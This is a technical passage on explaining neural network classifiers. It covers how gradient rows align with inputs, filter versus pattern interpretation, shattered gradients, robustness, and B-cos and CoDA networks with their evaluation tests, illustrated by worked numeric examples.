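The part of the row along the input produces the whole output of 5, with contributions of 4 and 1. The other part adds 2 to the first contribution and subtracts 2 from the second, so it changes how the output is divided but not the total. The squared cosine between the row and the input, here 0.5, is the share of the row's squared length that lies along the input. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so almost all of a row pointing in that direction would consist of contributions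 that cancel one another.

Alignment also has a geometric meaning. If we hold the row fixed, the local map is zero on a line through the origin at right angles to the row. The distance from x to that line is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos(w, x)|,

which is 1.58 at (2, 1). If the sign of the output decided the class, this would be the smallest change to the input that could alter the decision, provided that the same row applied all the way to the line.

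That condition fails here. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region is the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖ over all hidden units, where z is a unit's pre-activation and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. For units A and C this ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the nearest edge is closer than the line where the local map predicts 0. Moving 1.58 against the direction of the row reaches that line at (0.5, 1.5), but crosses the edge halfway, at (1.25, 1.25). The network's actual output at (0.5, 1.5) is 5, the same as at the start.

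### Good weights need not resemble the signal

Even a linear model, which uses one row for every input, can be poorly aligned with what it detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel measures a signal s plus a heartbeat d, and another measures only the heartbeat:

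x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1).

The weight vector (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because (s + d) − d = s. It gives the second channel a weight of the same size as the first, although the second contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who uses such weights to decide where to cut may remove the wrong tissue.

The contribution map has the same problem. With s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3), the contributions are 4 and −3, and the alignment is 0.14. With d = 30, the contributions are 31 and −30, and the alignment is 0.016. The model correctly outputs 1 both times, but its alignment is lower in the second case because it has a larger disturbance to cancel.

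A negative sign doesn't reliably identify the weights that only cancel noise. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average on the first channel but not on the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, with the same sign. The second channel contains no information about the class by itself (its correlation with the class label is 0.04), but adding it raises the correlation from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92 for the weighted sum.

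In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied this argument to deep networks. In their terms, the filter is the weight vector, the pattern is the direction in which the data vary with the signal, and the distractor is the part of the data that carries no information about the signal. In the heartbeat example, the filter must be perpendicular to the distractor direction (1, 1), which leaves only its length and sign to choose. If the signal lay along (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), the best filter would still be (1, −1), so the filter alone does not determine the pattern.

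A classifier's weights for one class also depend on the other classes. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fitted linear classifiers to two problems that shared one cluster of points but had different opposing classes. The best weights for the shared cluster differed greatly between the two problems, because the weights describe how to tell the classes apart, not what members of a class look like.

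### From filters to patterns

Finding the pattern requires data. For a linear model with output y, one can calculate it as

a = cov(x, y) / var(y),

the covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the output's variance. If s and d are independent, this gives (1, 0) in the heartbeat example. Neuroscientists use the conversion to interpret their models. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights can fall on sources that merely help to cancel correlated noise.

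When s = 1, multiplying the filter, the pattern and the output entry by entry gives contributions of 1 and 0, regardless of the heartbeat. These add up to the output, as 4 and −3 do, so both maps satisfy completeness and it cannot be used to choose between them. The pattern-based map shows where the signal is, but not how the model extracts it. Only the filter shows that raising the second channel by 1, with the first unchanged, lowers the output by 1.

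The filter does not always differ from the pattern. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the shortest weight vector that gives the right output points along the signal. Whether the inputs to trained networks mostly contain structured distractors or unstructured noise is an empirical question.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16. For each unit, they used a direction to estimate the signal in the input, subtracted the estimate, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the unit's output. A good direction should make this prediction poor. The units' own weight vectors removed some of the information about the output in the first layer, but did little better than random directions in higher layers. Directions learned from the data removed far more, which suggests that most units do use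 their weights to cancel distractors.

*SpecXAI* describes a related effect in AlexNet and VGG-11. The leading patterns in these networks' matrices had noticeable weights on the background, but the channels' contributions at each background location cancelled out. A picture of the weights alone would therefore exaggerate how much the background matters.

To test whole explanations, Kindermans and colleagues divided images into 9-by-9-pixel patches and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those an explanation ranked highest. Ranking by learned patterns, with separate patterns for units that were on and off, reduced the classifier's confidence fastest by a large margin. The ordinary contribution map did only slightly better than a map based on squared weights. A simpler version of the pattern method, with one pattern per unit, did worse than both maps, even though its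 directions had done better than the weight vectors in the unit-by-unit test. Better estimates of each unit's signal therefore do not guarantee a better explanation of the network.

### Gradients that decorrelate with depth

Depth can make rows look noisy even without distractors. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how similar the gradients of a randomly initialised ReLU network are at two inputs. Each gradient entry is a sum over active paths, as described in the second section. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is the share of active paths that the inputs have in common.

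Suppose each input turns on half of the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Then half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. Each layer halves the share of common paths, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ. Skip connections add paths around each layer that are open for both inputs. Averaging 1 for the skip connection and 1/2 for the layer gives a factor of 3/4 per layer. Batch normalisation slows the decline much further, because the skip connections carry a growing signal while the output of each new layer stays the same size.

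| Network at initialisation | Correlation after L layers | L = 10 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2ᴸ | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Skip connections | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.056 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Skip connections and batch normalisation | about 1/√L | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Shrinking each layer's output before adding it to the skip connection also helps. For 100 layers with batch normalisation, the predicted correlation is 0.1 without shrinking and 0.7 when the outputs are shrunk to a tenth of their size.

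This matters for alignment because if two similar photographs have nearly uncorrelated rows, at most one of the rows can look much like its photograph.

Experiments showed the same trend as these theoretical rates. Balduzzi and colleagues computed the gradients of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated, while a 50-layer network with skip connections kept some structure. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the gradients for different images also became more like independent noise as depth increased, and this happened much faster in networks without skip connections.

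Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training, so the table can't be used to predict the correlations in a trained classifier. As mentioned in the second section, Gamba and colleagues found similar affine maps in nearby regions of trained networks, which supports that expectation. Some instability remains, though. Lee and colleagues call the derivatives of deep networks inherently unstable, and propose a training objective that pushes region boundaries away from the data. They distinguish stable derivatives from stable outputs, because a gradient can be the same throughout a region and still be large enough for a small change in the input to alter the prediction.

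### Robust networks have better-aligned rows

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of networks trained this way show structures from the input image, and called this an unexpected benefit.

Etmann and colleagues use the distance formula above to explain the benefit. A classifier is robust at x if the nearest input with a different predicted class is far away. For a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, that distance is exactly ‖x‖ |cos(w, x)|. Training can't change the length of the images, so it can make such a classifier more robust only by improving its alignment.

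With several classes, the relevant row is the difference g between the predicted class's row and that of its nearest competitor. For a bias-free ReLU network, ‖x‖ |cos(g, x)| is the distance at which the current local map would change the prediction. Biases weaken the connection, because the distance can then be as large as

‖x‖ |cos(g, x)| + |β| / ‖g‖,

where β is the difference between the two classes' bias remainders. A network can therefore be robust with poorly aligned rows if its biases separate the classes.

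To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, which makes networks more robust. They used seven penalty strengths and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST in the same way. For 1,000 images per model, they computed ‖x‖ |cos(w, x)| for the predicted class and used several attacks to search for the smallest change that altered the prediction.

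On ImageNet, the median of ‖x‖ |cos(w, x)| rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the biases began to account for much of the gap between the classes. On both datasets, the distances predicted by the local maps correlated closely with those found by a strong attack. Extrapolating beyond the linear region was therefore much less misleading in these networks than in the three-unit example.

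For individual ImageNet images, however, there was no visible correlation between robustness and alignment. The median of the signed cosine was close to zero, so the row for the predicted class pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The rise in the absolute value means that the rows moved further from a right angle to the images, in both directions, which does not show that they came to look like the images. Etmann and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the strong nonlinearity of ImageNet classifiers and suspect that the penalty made the networks more linear as well as more robust.

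Other training methods have similar effects. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization (2020)* trains robust representations without class labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting gradients looked less noisy and more like the original images, though the evidence is a visual comparison. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning (2019)* trains networks so that their gradient maps stay the same when an image changes slightly. This also improved the maps for unaltered images, with little effect on accuracy. However, *Get Fooled for the Right Reason (2021)* notes that robust models are less accurate on ordinary images, and that almost all the best methods of the time relied on adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation.

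A loss can reward alignment directly. Etmann and colleagues suggest adding the penalty

λ(‖x‖²‖w‖² − (w·x)²),

where λ sets its strength. The bracket equals ‖x‖² times the squared length of the part of the row at right angles to the input, which comes to 25 for the three-unit network at (2, 1). It is zero only when the row lies exactly along the input or vanishes. But the network can also reduce the penalty by making the whole row shorter, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of better alignment from that of smaller gradients.

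None of these results shows that the pixels with large gradients are the ones that matter for the task. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). They ranked pixels by gradient size and trained new models on images that kept only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. If gradients highlight useful features, the highest-ranked pixels should produce better models. Ordinary classifiers could fail this test badly, while adversarially trained ones passed. In images made of a digit and an uninformative block, the gradients of ordinary classifiers highlighted the block as well as the digit. Robust training thus appears to do more than make the rows look better, although this test measures the gradient's size and not its alignment.

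### Why perfect alignment proves nothing

More recent work on alignment focuses on networks designed to produce it. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) argues that if a unit responds strongly only when its weights point along its input, the weights roughly show the input that caused the response. By contrast, Groß and colleagues (2026) write that the rows of ReLU networks do not in general have this interpretation.

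A high cosine with the whole image is not enough to justify the interpretation. In the rank-one map from the first section, the maps for "dog" and "cat" are both perfectly aligned with the image, so they divide their logits among the pixels in the same proportions. Perfectly aligned maps therefore cannot show which part of the image supports which class.

A useful row would resemble the relevant part of the image and be close to zero elsewhere, which lowers its cosine with the image. If a dog's pixels account for a quarter of an image's squared length, a row that copies the dog exactly and is zero elsewhere has a cosine of only 0.5 with the image. Raising that cosine to 1 would make the explanation worse.

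The cosine also depends on how the input is encoded. In the first section's example, the weights for a flat of 100 square metres that is 20 years old are (3, −2), and their cosine with the input is 0.71. If we measure the area in square feet, the area becomes about 1,076 and its weight about 0.28. The contributions are still 300 and −40, but the cosine drops to 0.12. Subtracting a constant from the features, as image classifiers usually do, also changes the cosine. If we subtract 1 from both features of the three-unit network's input (2, 1) and adjust the network to compensate, the row is still (3, −1), but its cosine with the new input, (1, 0), is 0.95 instead of 0.71.

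Etmann and colleagues give a related warning about MNIST, where most pixels are zero. A row may have nonzero weights in an empty area because a stroke there would have changed the class, which is useful information about the prediction. Those weights add nothing to the dot product but increase the row's norm, so they reduce its alignment with the image.

The cosine between a row and the image is more informative when the matrix wasn't chosen to align with the image. In a bias-free ReLU network, the row is the gradient, which the network builds from the same trained weights for every image. These weights can't copy each new image as the rank-one map does, so a high cosine on unfamiliar images shows that the network has learned directions that recur in the data. But those directions could belong to either the object or a background that often appears with it.

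## Architectures trained so that the map aligns with the input

Adversarial training and alignment penalties change how a network learns without changing its units. Other researchers have redesigned the units so that a unit's output can be large only when its weights point in the direction of its input. By comparison, an older recurrent network gives exact contributions but does not constrain the direction of its weights.

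### Exact contributions without alignment

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, built a network that reads text one character at a time and predicts the next character. It keeps a state vector h, and every character of the alphabet has its own trained matrix M and trained vector c. Reading character x_t updates the state to

h_t = M(x_t)h_{t−1} + c(x_t).

The network has no activation function, so its nonlinearity comes entirely from switching between matrices. A final matrix and bias turn the state into logits.

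Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0. The letter "a" doubles it and adds 1, and the letter "b" reverses its sign and adds 3. The string "ab" takes the state to 1 and then 2, with contributions of −1 from "a" and 3 from "b". The string "aa" takes it to 1 and then 3, with contributions of 2 and 1. Each letter adds an amount that the matrices of later letters then transform, so its contribution depends on the letters after it but not on those before it.

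If we encode each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, this is dynamic linearity with a bias remainder, which comes from the starting state and the final bias. In a network trained on Wikipedia text, the final bias alone reproduced the overall letter frequencies. After "annual reve", the contributions of the letters in "reve" favoured "r", as in "reverse", but those of "annual" tipped the prediction to "n", as in "revenue". With about 1.3 million parameters, the network predicted this text as well as a long short-term memory network of the same size. A version with one matrix for all characters did far worse.

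This design does not make the weights resemble the input. Rewriting the state in different coordinates changes the angles between weights and states but leaves all predictions and contributions the same. Foerster and colleagues changed coordinates to decode a network that counts nested brackets. In the right coordinates, the network stored each count as the position of a single 1, and an opening bracket moved that 1 by one place.

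The network needs a separate matrix for every possible input symbol. This is practical for 27 characters, but when the symbols were the 729 possible pairs of characters, the network performed worse than the long short-term memory network. There are far too many possible images to store a matrix for each one. For continuous inputs, Foerster and colleagues suggested using an additional network to generate the weights.

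### Units that compute their own weights

CoDA-Nets generate weights inside each unit. For an input x with d entries, the dynamic alignment unit of Böhle and colleagues computes

w(x) = g(ABx + b), with output w(x)·x.

The d × r matrix A, the r × d matrix B and the bias vector b are trained parameters. The bias doesn't break completeness, because it only helps to determine the weights. The function g changes the length of a vector but not its direction. One version of g scales every vector to length 1. The other, called squashing, changes a length u to u²/(1 + u²), so a length of 3 becomes 0.9 and a length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

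Both versions keep the length of w(x) at or below 1, and so

w(x)·x = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(w(x), x) ≤ ‖x‖.

An ordinary unit can raise its output by lengthening its weights. In a dynamic alignment unit, longer weights soon stop helping, and the unit can't change the length of its input, so it can raise its output further mainly by increasing the cosine of the angle between w(x) and x. Training that maximises a unit's average output over a set of inputs therefore turns w(x) towards x.

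Without a further restriction, perfect alignment would be trivial. If AB were the identity matrix and b were zero, g could rescale x to unit length, giving w(x) = x/‖x‖. The unit would output ‖x‖ for every input, and its weights would be the rank-one map from the first section. Making r much smaller than d prevents this, because the generated weights can then vary in only r directions, and the unit's average output is highest when those directions are used for the most frequent patterns. Böhle and colleagues showed this with a unit of rank 3 and 3,072 noisy copies of three handwritten digits. After they maximised the unit's average output, the eigenvectors of AB showed the three digits without the noise.

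Classification depends on patterns that distinguish the classes. Böhle and colleagues used one unit per class and trained each unit to give high outputs for its own class and low outputs for the others. On noisy digits, the weights did not reflect the noise, which was unrelated to the labels. When the classifier misclassified a 3 as a 5, its weights for "3" were negative on the digit's unusually long top stroke.

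A stack of such layers is dynamically linear by the composition rule, and its output is bounded whatever its parameters. But the training loss is nearly flat once the correct class has a high probability, so training can stop improving the alignment early. A logit of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99. If the bound on the logit is 100, a single unit reaches 4.6 with a cosine of only 0.046. Dividing the output by 20 lowers the bound to 5 and raises the required cosine to 0.92. Böhle and colleagues call this divisor the temperature. They used 1,000 for one of their CIFAR-10 networks and 6,400 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

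Generating weights for every unit at every image position takes a lot of time and memory. To reduce the cost, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, replaced the length of ABx with an upper limit on it, ‖A‖‖Bx‖, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. Without b, the output becomes

(Bx)·(Aᵀx) / (‖A‖ ‖Bx‖),

which is a product of two vectors with r entries, so the software never has to form the d weights. They also put CoDA layers on top of the early layers of an ordinary pretrained network. The contributions in such a hybrid are exact, but they belong to features that the ordinary layers compute from image patches, not to pixels.

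### The B-cos transform

The B-cos transform, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the same bound but uses stored weights. It divides the weight vector w by its length to get the unit vector ŵ and computes

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

Since ŵᵀx equals ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), the output has magnitude ‖x‖ |cos(x, ŵ)|^B and the same sign as the cosine. The designer chooses the exponent B. With B = 1, the transform is an ordinary linear unit with a weight vector of length 1. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives 81% of the maximum output ‖x‖, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 1%. Other researchers had tested an equivalent unit with B = 2 in 2018 to improve accuracy rather than interpretability.

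The factor |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) is a gate between 0 and 1. The unit's dynamic weights are therefore

w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ,

a shortened copy of the trained weight vector. For a layer, we can put the gates on the diagonal of a matrix D and the unit weight vectors in the rows of Ŵ. The network then computes

f(x) = D_L(x)Ŵ_L ⋯ D₂(x)Ŵ₂D₁(x)Ŵ₁x,

which is the ReLU formula from the second section with graded gates in place of zeros and ones, and with gates in the last layer too. For B greater than 1, the layers are already nonlinear and need no activation function.

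In a convolutional layer, the software computes the cosine separately for each image patch. It applies the convolution with ŵ and divides the result by the patch's length, which it computes from the sum of the squared inputs in the patch. To extract the dynamic weights, it differentiates the network while holding the gates constant, so these weights are a detached Jacobian.

### Three exact rows for one unit

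Suppose one unit has ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2, and its input is x = (3, 4). The input has length 5, so its cosine with ŵ is 3/5 = 0.6, and the output is 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The dynamic weights are 0.6 · (1, 0) = (0.6, 0).

Scaling the input by a positive factor leaves the cosine unchanged and scales the output by the same factor. The true Jacobian therefore also reproduces the output exactly, by the argument from the second section, and so does the rank-one map.

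| Row | Values | Contributions | Sum | Cosine with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 and 0 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| True Jacobian | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.952 and −1.152 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| Rank-one map | (0.216, 0.288) | 0.648 and 1.152 | 1.8 | 1.00 |

All three rows are complete and the rank-one map is the best aligned, so neither completeness nor alignment is a reason to prefer the dynamic weights. They are useful because they show what the unit has learned, which is to weight the first feature and not the second. The rank-one map attributes most of the output to the second feature only because that feature has the larger value.

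The Jacobian gives the second feature a negative value, because raising it turns the input away from ŵ and closes the gate a little. For a positive cosine c, the Jacobian of a B-cos unit is

c^(B−1) [Bŵ − (B − 1)c x/‖x‖].

The gradient of a B-cos unit is a mixture of its trained weights and a negative copy of the input. If gradients were used to explain an image classifier, every unit would subtract a faint copy of its input, even when that input had nothing to do with the unit's pattern. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the dynamic weights of a text classifier with its gradients, and the explanations did worse on all three of the paper's tests.

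The Jacobian is still the right tool for predicting the effect of a small change. If the second feature rises from 4 to 5, the output falls from 1.8 to 1.54, although that feature's contribution is zero.

Now add a second unit with weights (0, 1), which outputs 4 · 0.8 = 3.2, and feed both outputs into a final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). The final unit receives (1.8, 3.2), its gate is 0.991, and it outputs 3.61. Its row for the original input is

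0.991 · (0.6 · 0.6, 0.8 · 0.8) = (0.357, 0.634),

with contributions of 1.07 and 2.54.

### How much of the alignment argument is proved

The argument that training aligns B-cos networks starts with two facts about a single unit. Its output can't exceed ‖x‖, because ŵ has length 1 and no cosine exceeds 1, and it equals ‖x‖ only if x points in the same direction as ŵ.

Böhle and colleagues then extend the bound to a whole network. If each of a layer's n units outputs at most ‖a‖, the length of the layer's input a, then the layer's output vector has length at most √n ‖a‖. Repeating this for every layer gives a limit on the final logit that doesn't depend on the weights, and the network reaches this limit only if all its units align with their inputs.

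This is also provable for a plain stack of layers, but no useful network would reach the bound. In the two-layer example, the bound is √2 · 5 ≈ 7.07. To reach it, both first-layer units would need the weights (0.6, 0.8), which would make one of them redundant. A convolutional layer would have to align one weight vector with every patch of the image. The bound therefore shows that alignment raises the output, but not how much alignment a trained network will have.

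The argument also needs a loss that encourages large outputs. Binary cross-entropy converts each logit separately into a probability and compares it with the label. Raising the correct class's logit always lowers the loss for that class, though by less as the probability approaches 1. For the other classes, large negative logits lower the loss, and a unit can produce them by pointing its weight vector away from its input.

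Training might increase the logits by aligning each layer's weights with patterns typical of the class, and the product of the matrices might then resemble those patterns. Böhle and colleagues write only that the matrices can be expected to align. Training may produce only modest alignment, or alignment with patterns in the background. Only measurements can show whether the rows of a trained network's product matrix resemble the relevant parts of an image.

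The expectation holds in a simple case, the two problems from the previous section that shared one cluster of points. As Böhle and colleagues raised B, the best weights in both problems turned towards the shared cluster and eventually became the same, regardless of the opposing class.

The heartbeat example from the previous section shows a drawback of this. A linear unit with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal there, but a B-cos unit with B = 2 and the same direction outputs 0.1 for the input (4, 3) and 0.012 for (31, 30), although the signal is 1 in both cases. The second output is smaller because the stronger heartbeat lowers the cosine. Raising B thus discourages weights that only cancel distractors, which makes rows easier to read but also takes away a useful way to remove noise.

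Normalisation layers weaken the argument further. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) point out in *B-cosification* that batch normalisation divides a unit's output by its spread, so multiplying all of the unit's outputs by a constant has no effect. A unit with low cosines for every input can therefore still pass on a strong signal, whether or not its weights have length 1. Rescaling does not change the ratio between a unit's outputs for different inputs. If two inputs of equal length have cosines of 0.2 and 0.1, the first produces twice the output of the second when B = 1 and four times the output when B = 2. In networks with normalisation, the pressure to align must come from the larger ratio that a higher B produces, since the bound no longer limits the output.

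### Choices in the architecture and the training

Most of the remaining design choices in B-cos networks keep the map complete or make it easier to read. The layers have no biases, for the reasons given in the third section. Böhle and colleagues' first version also removed batch normalisation. The 2023 version restored normalisation without its trained additive term and, for batch normalisation, without the stored mean, because both would add a bias remainder. In vision transformers, Böhle and colleagues kept the query, key and value matrices linear and converted only the matrix that combines the attention heads, which worked best in their tests. The trained position vectors remained as an external bias.

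Without normalisation, the signal fades quickly. A gate of 0.1 in each of nine layers would shrink it by a factor of a billion. For their CIFAR-10 networks with B = 2, Böhle and colleagues therefore multiplied the output of every layer by about 89 and divided the final output by about 63,000. These constants scale all contributions equally, so their proportions stay the same.

Some B-cos networks use MaxOut, which computes two B-cos transforms with different weights and passes on the larger result. For a given input this selects one weight vector, so the network remains dynamically linear. At least one of the two vectors still has to align well for the output to be large. ReLU would also preserve both properties, but networks without normalisation were easier to train with MaxOut, possibly because ReLU units can get stuck at zero. MaxOut also allows a fair comparison with B = 1, because at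 that setting a network without an activation function would be a linear model.

Binary cross-entropy fits the alignment argument better than the usual softmax cross-entropy, which depends only on the differences between logits. The evidence that this matters is mixed. In the text classifier of Wang and colleagues, binary cross-entropy improved one of the three explanation measures and slightly worsened the other two.

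Before computing the probabilities, Böhle and colleagues add a fixed number to every logit. For C classes it is

log(1/(C − 1)),

which gives each class a probability of 1/C when the network outputs zero. With 1,000 classes the number is −6.9. A wrong class then has almost no loss at an output of zero, whereas the correct class needs an output of 11.5 for a probability of 0.99. This encourages the network to find positive evidence for the correct class instead of negative evidence against all the others. The contributions add up to the network's output before this constant, which is the same for every class and every image.

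On ImageNet, some networks still used the image border despite the constant, as the third section described. Changing the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C solved this problem. The loss for a wrong class is then lowest when its output is exactly zero, which means its row is at right angles to the image.

Each pixel has six colour values, [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b], so that dark pixels can contribute as much as bright ones, as in the first section's example of handwritten digits. Some imbalance remains because the bound depends on the length of this vector, which is 1.22 for a mid-grey pixel and 1.73 for a black or white one.

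The six values also allow a row of W(x) to be displayed in colour. Alignment affects the direction of the weights but not their length, so the colour must be recoverable from the direction alone. Six values give every colour its own direction, whereas with three, a nearly black red and a bright red have the same one. The red value at a pixel is the weight on r divided by the sum of the weights on r and 1−r, so weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give a red value of 0.75. Longer weight vectors appear more opaque. Böhle and colleagues' colour pictures include only pixels with a positive total contribution, so they look cleaner than the full map but leave out the evidence against a class.

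### Converting pretrained networks

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert existing networks into B-cos networks, a process they call B-cosification. They treat an ordinary network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and biases. The table compares the three kinds of image classifier.

| Property | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | B-cosified |
|---|---|---|---|
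| Colour values per pixel | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Inputs shifted and rescaled | yes | no | yes |
| Weights of length 1 | no | yes | no |
| Activation function | ReLU | none | ReLU |
| Biases | yes | no | no |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Changing the colour encoding doesn't alter the predictions. Ordinary classifiers subtract the average of each colour and divide by its standard deviation, which turns a brightness s into s′. The same procedure turns 1 − s into −s′. If the original first layer had weight w for s′, the converted layer has w/2 for s′ and −w/2 for −s′, and the two terms add up to ws′. The ReLUs can stay because a ReLU is a MaxOut unit whose second weight vector is zero. Arya and colleagues also keep the lengths of the trained weights, since forcing them to 1 would disrupt the network.

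In a converted network, subtracting the averages gives a pixel of exactly average colour the value zero in all six channels, so it can't contribute to the map even if its colour matters for the class. No pixel has this problem in a network trained from scratch with six colour values.

At this stage, the network makes the same predictions as before, and its rows are as hard to read as an ordinary network's. Arya and colleagues then raise B to 2, remove the biases and train the network further to restore its accuracy. After one pass through the training data, the pictures of its rows already resembled those of B-cos networks trained from scratch. The converted DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, reached the accuracy of its from-scratch counterpart 4.7 times faster than training from scratch did, and a small vision transformer did so nine times faster. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP,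 a model that matches images with text.

Wang and colleagues adapted the method to BERT and two related language models for text classification. They removed all biases, including those in attention and layer normalisation, and replaced the linear layers with B-cos transforms. They also removed the tanh activation from the prediction head, since its gate, tanh(z)/z, is numerically unstable when z is close to zero. A token's contribution is the map's row for that token multiplied by the sum of its word, position and segment embeddings, so the map is complete but doesn't separate the effect of a word from that of its position.

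Arya and colleagues convert image classifiers that can already do their task. A pretrained language model usually still has to learn its task, so Wang and colleagues compared three ways to combine conversion with task training, using film reviews. Doing both at the same time was the most efficient and took half as many training steps as ordinary fine-tuning. Learning the task before conversion gave similar results but took longer. Converting first and training on general text for many more steps eventually gave better accuracy and explanations.

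B = 1.5 was chosen because higher values made the classifier rely on too few tokens. On social media posts labelled as toxic or not, the classifier with B = 2.5 gave more weight to the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, which carry no meaning. It also relied more on misleading words. Among posts containing the word "black", 49% were labelled toxic, but the ordinary classifier predicted that 53% were toxic, the version with B = 1.5 predicted 57%, and the version with B = 2.5 predicted 74%. Stronger pressure to align the map with the input can thus make a classifier rely more on misleading patterns, although the resulting map may make the problem easier to notice.

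### Sum aggregation in graph networks

A graph network also combines the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and this step must fit the composition rule too. The B-cos graph networks of Groß and colleagues require sum aggregation, in which each node adds up the vectors it receives. For a given graph, this is multiplication by a constant matrix of zeros and ones, so the whole network stays dynamically linear with B-cos layers before or after it.

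Completeness alone would also allow averaging, which is linear for a given graph, or taking the maximum, which selects entries as max pooling does. But a sum, unlike an average, also reflects the number of identical neighbours, which can matter in a molecule.

The order of the two steps affects both the output and the contributions. Suppose a node receives (3, 4) and (3, −4) from two neighbours, and the unit again has ŵ = (1, 0) and B = 2. If the node adds the vectors first, the sum (6, 0) is perfectly aligned with ŵ, so the output is 6 and each neighbour contributes 3. If the unit processes each vector before the sum, each neighbour contributes 1.8 and the output is 3.6. When the sum comes first, a neighbour's contribution depends on the other neighbours' vectors, because they all share one gate.

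## What has been measured: accuracy and quality of explanation

B-cos networks are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on many tasks, and their contribution maps score better than most competing explanations in most tests. The exceptions matter because each test measures a different property. Research groups in Saarbrücken, where Böhle and colleagues developed B-cos networks, produced most of these results and devised several of the tests.

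### What the tests measure

The usual test for image classifiers is the grid pointing game, which dates from the work on CoDA-Nets. Researchers join nine images, each from a different class, into a 3-by-3 grid and compute a contribution map for each of the nine classes' logits. The score is the share of a map's positive contributions that lies in the cell showing that logit's class. If the positive contributions to "dog" add up to 20 and 18 of that total comes from the dog's cell, the score is 90%.

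Unlike completeness and alignment, this test can detect the flaw in the rank-one map from the first section. That map divides every logit among the pixels in the same proportions. If all nine logits are positive, the nine scores add up to 100%, so their average is exactly one ninth, or about 11.1%. Any other explanation that ignores the class gets the same average.

The game relies on the network treating each cell roughly as it would treat the image alone. To make this more likely, Böhle and colleagues build their 500 grids from images that the network classifies correctly and most confidently. They also note that the score penalises small positive contributions from the wrong cells even if the network used them.

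Removal tests check whether the features with the largest contributions affect the prediction. For text, Wang and colleagues measure comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency, the fall after masking all the other tokens. Suppose a classifier gives "sports" a probability of 95%. If masking the top fifth of the tokens lowers this to 35%, comprehensiveness is 60 points. If keeping only those tokens raises it to 97%, sufficiency is −2 points, and lower sufficiency is better. Wang and colleagues average both measures over nine cut-offs, from 10% to 90% of the tokens. A weakness of removal tests is that masked text differs from the training data, which can itself change the prediction.

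A third kind of test compares the explanation with a known rationale, meaning the part of the input that determines the label. For graphs, Groß and colleagues take the k nodes with the largest contributions, where k is the number of nodes in the rationale. They then divide the number of nodes that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. If four of the five nodes in a rationale are identified, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

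Overlap with a rationale measures whether a map is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people know about the task, rather than whether it is faithful to what the network computed. If a classifier recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map highlights the lawn, even though people would expect it to highlight the dog. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos maps are faithful by construction, because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. But the rank-one map adds up exactly too, so the argument also depends on the reasons for preferring the dynamic weights to other exact matrices. Removal tests provide some evidence on this point, although a feature's contribution can legitimately differ from the effect of removing it, as it does in the three-unit network.

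### Image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues tested a network of nine convolutional layers with B-cos transforms and no other nonlinearity. With B = 2 it classified 91.5% of the test images correctly, about as many as a standard ResNet-20 (91.2%). With MaxOut units, they could vary B from 1 upwards:

| B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
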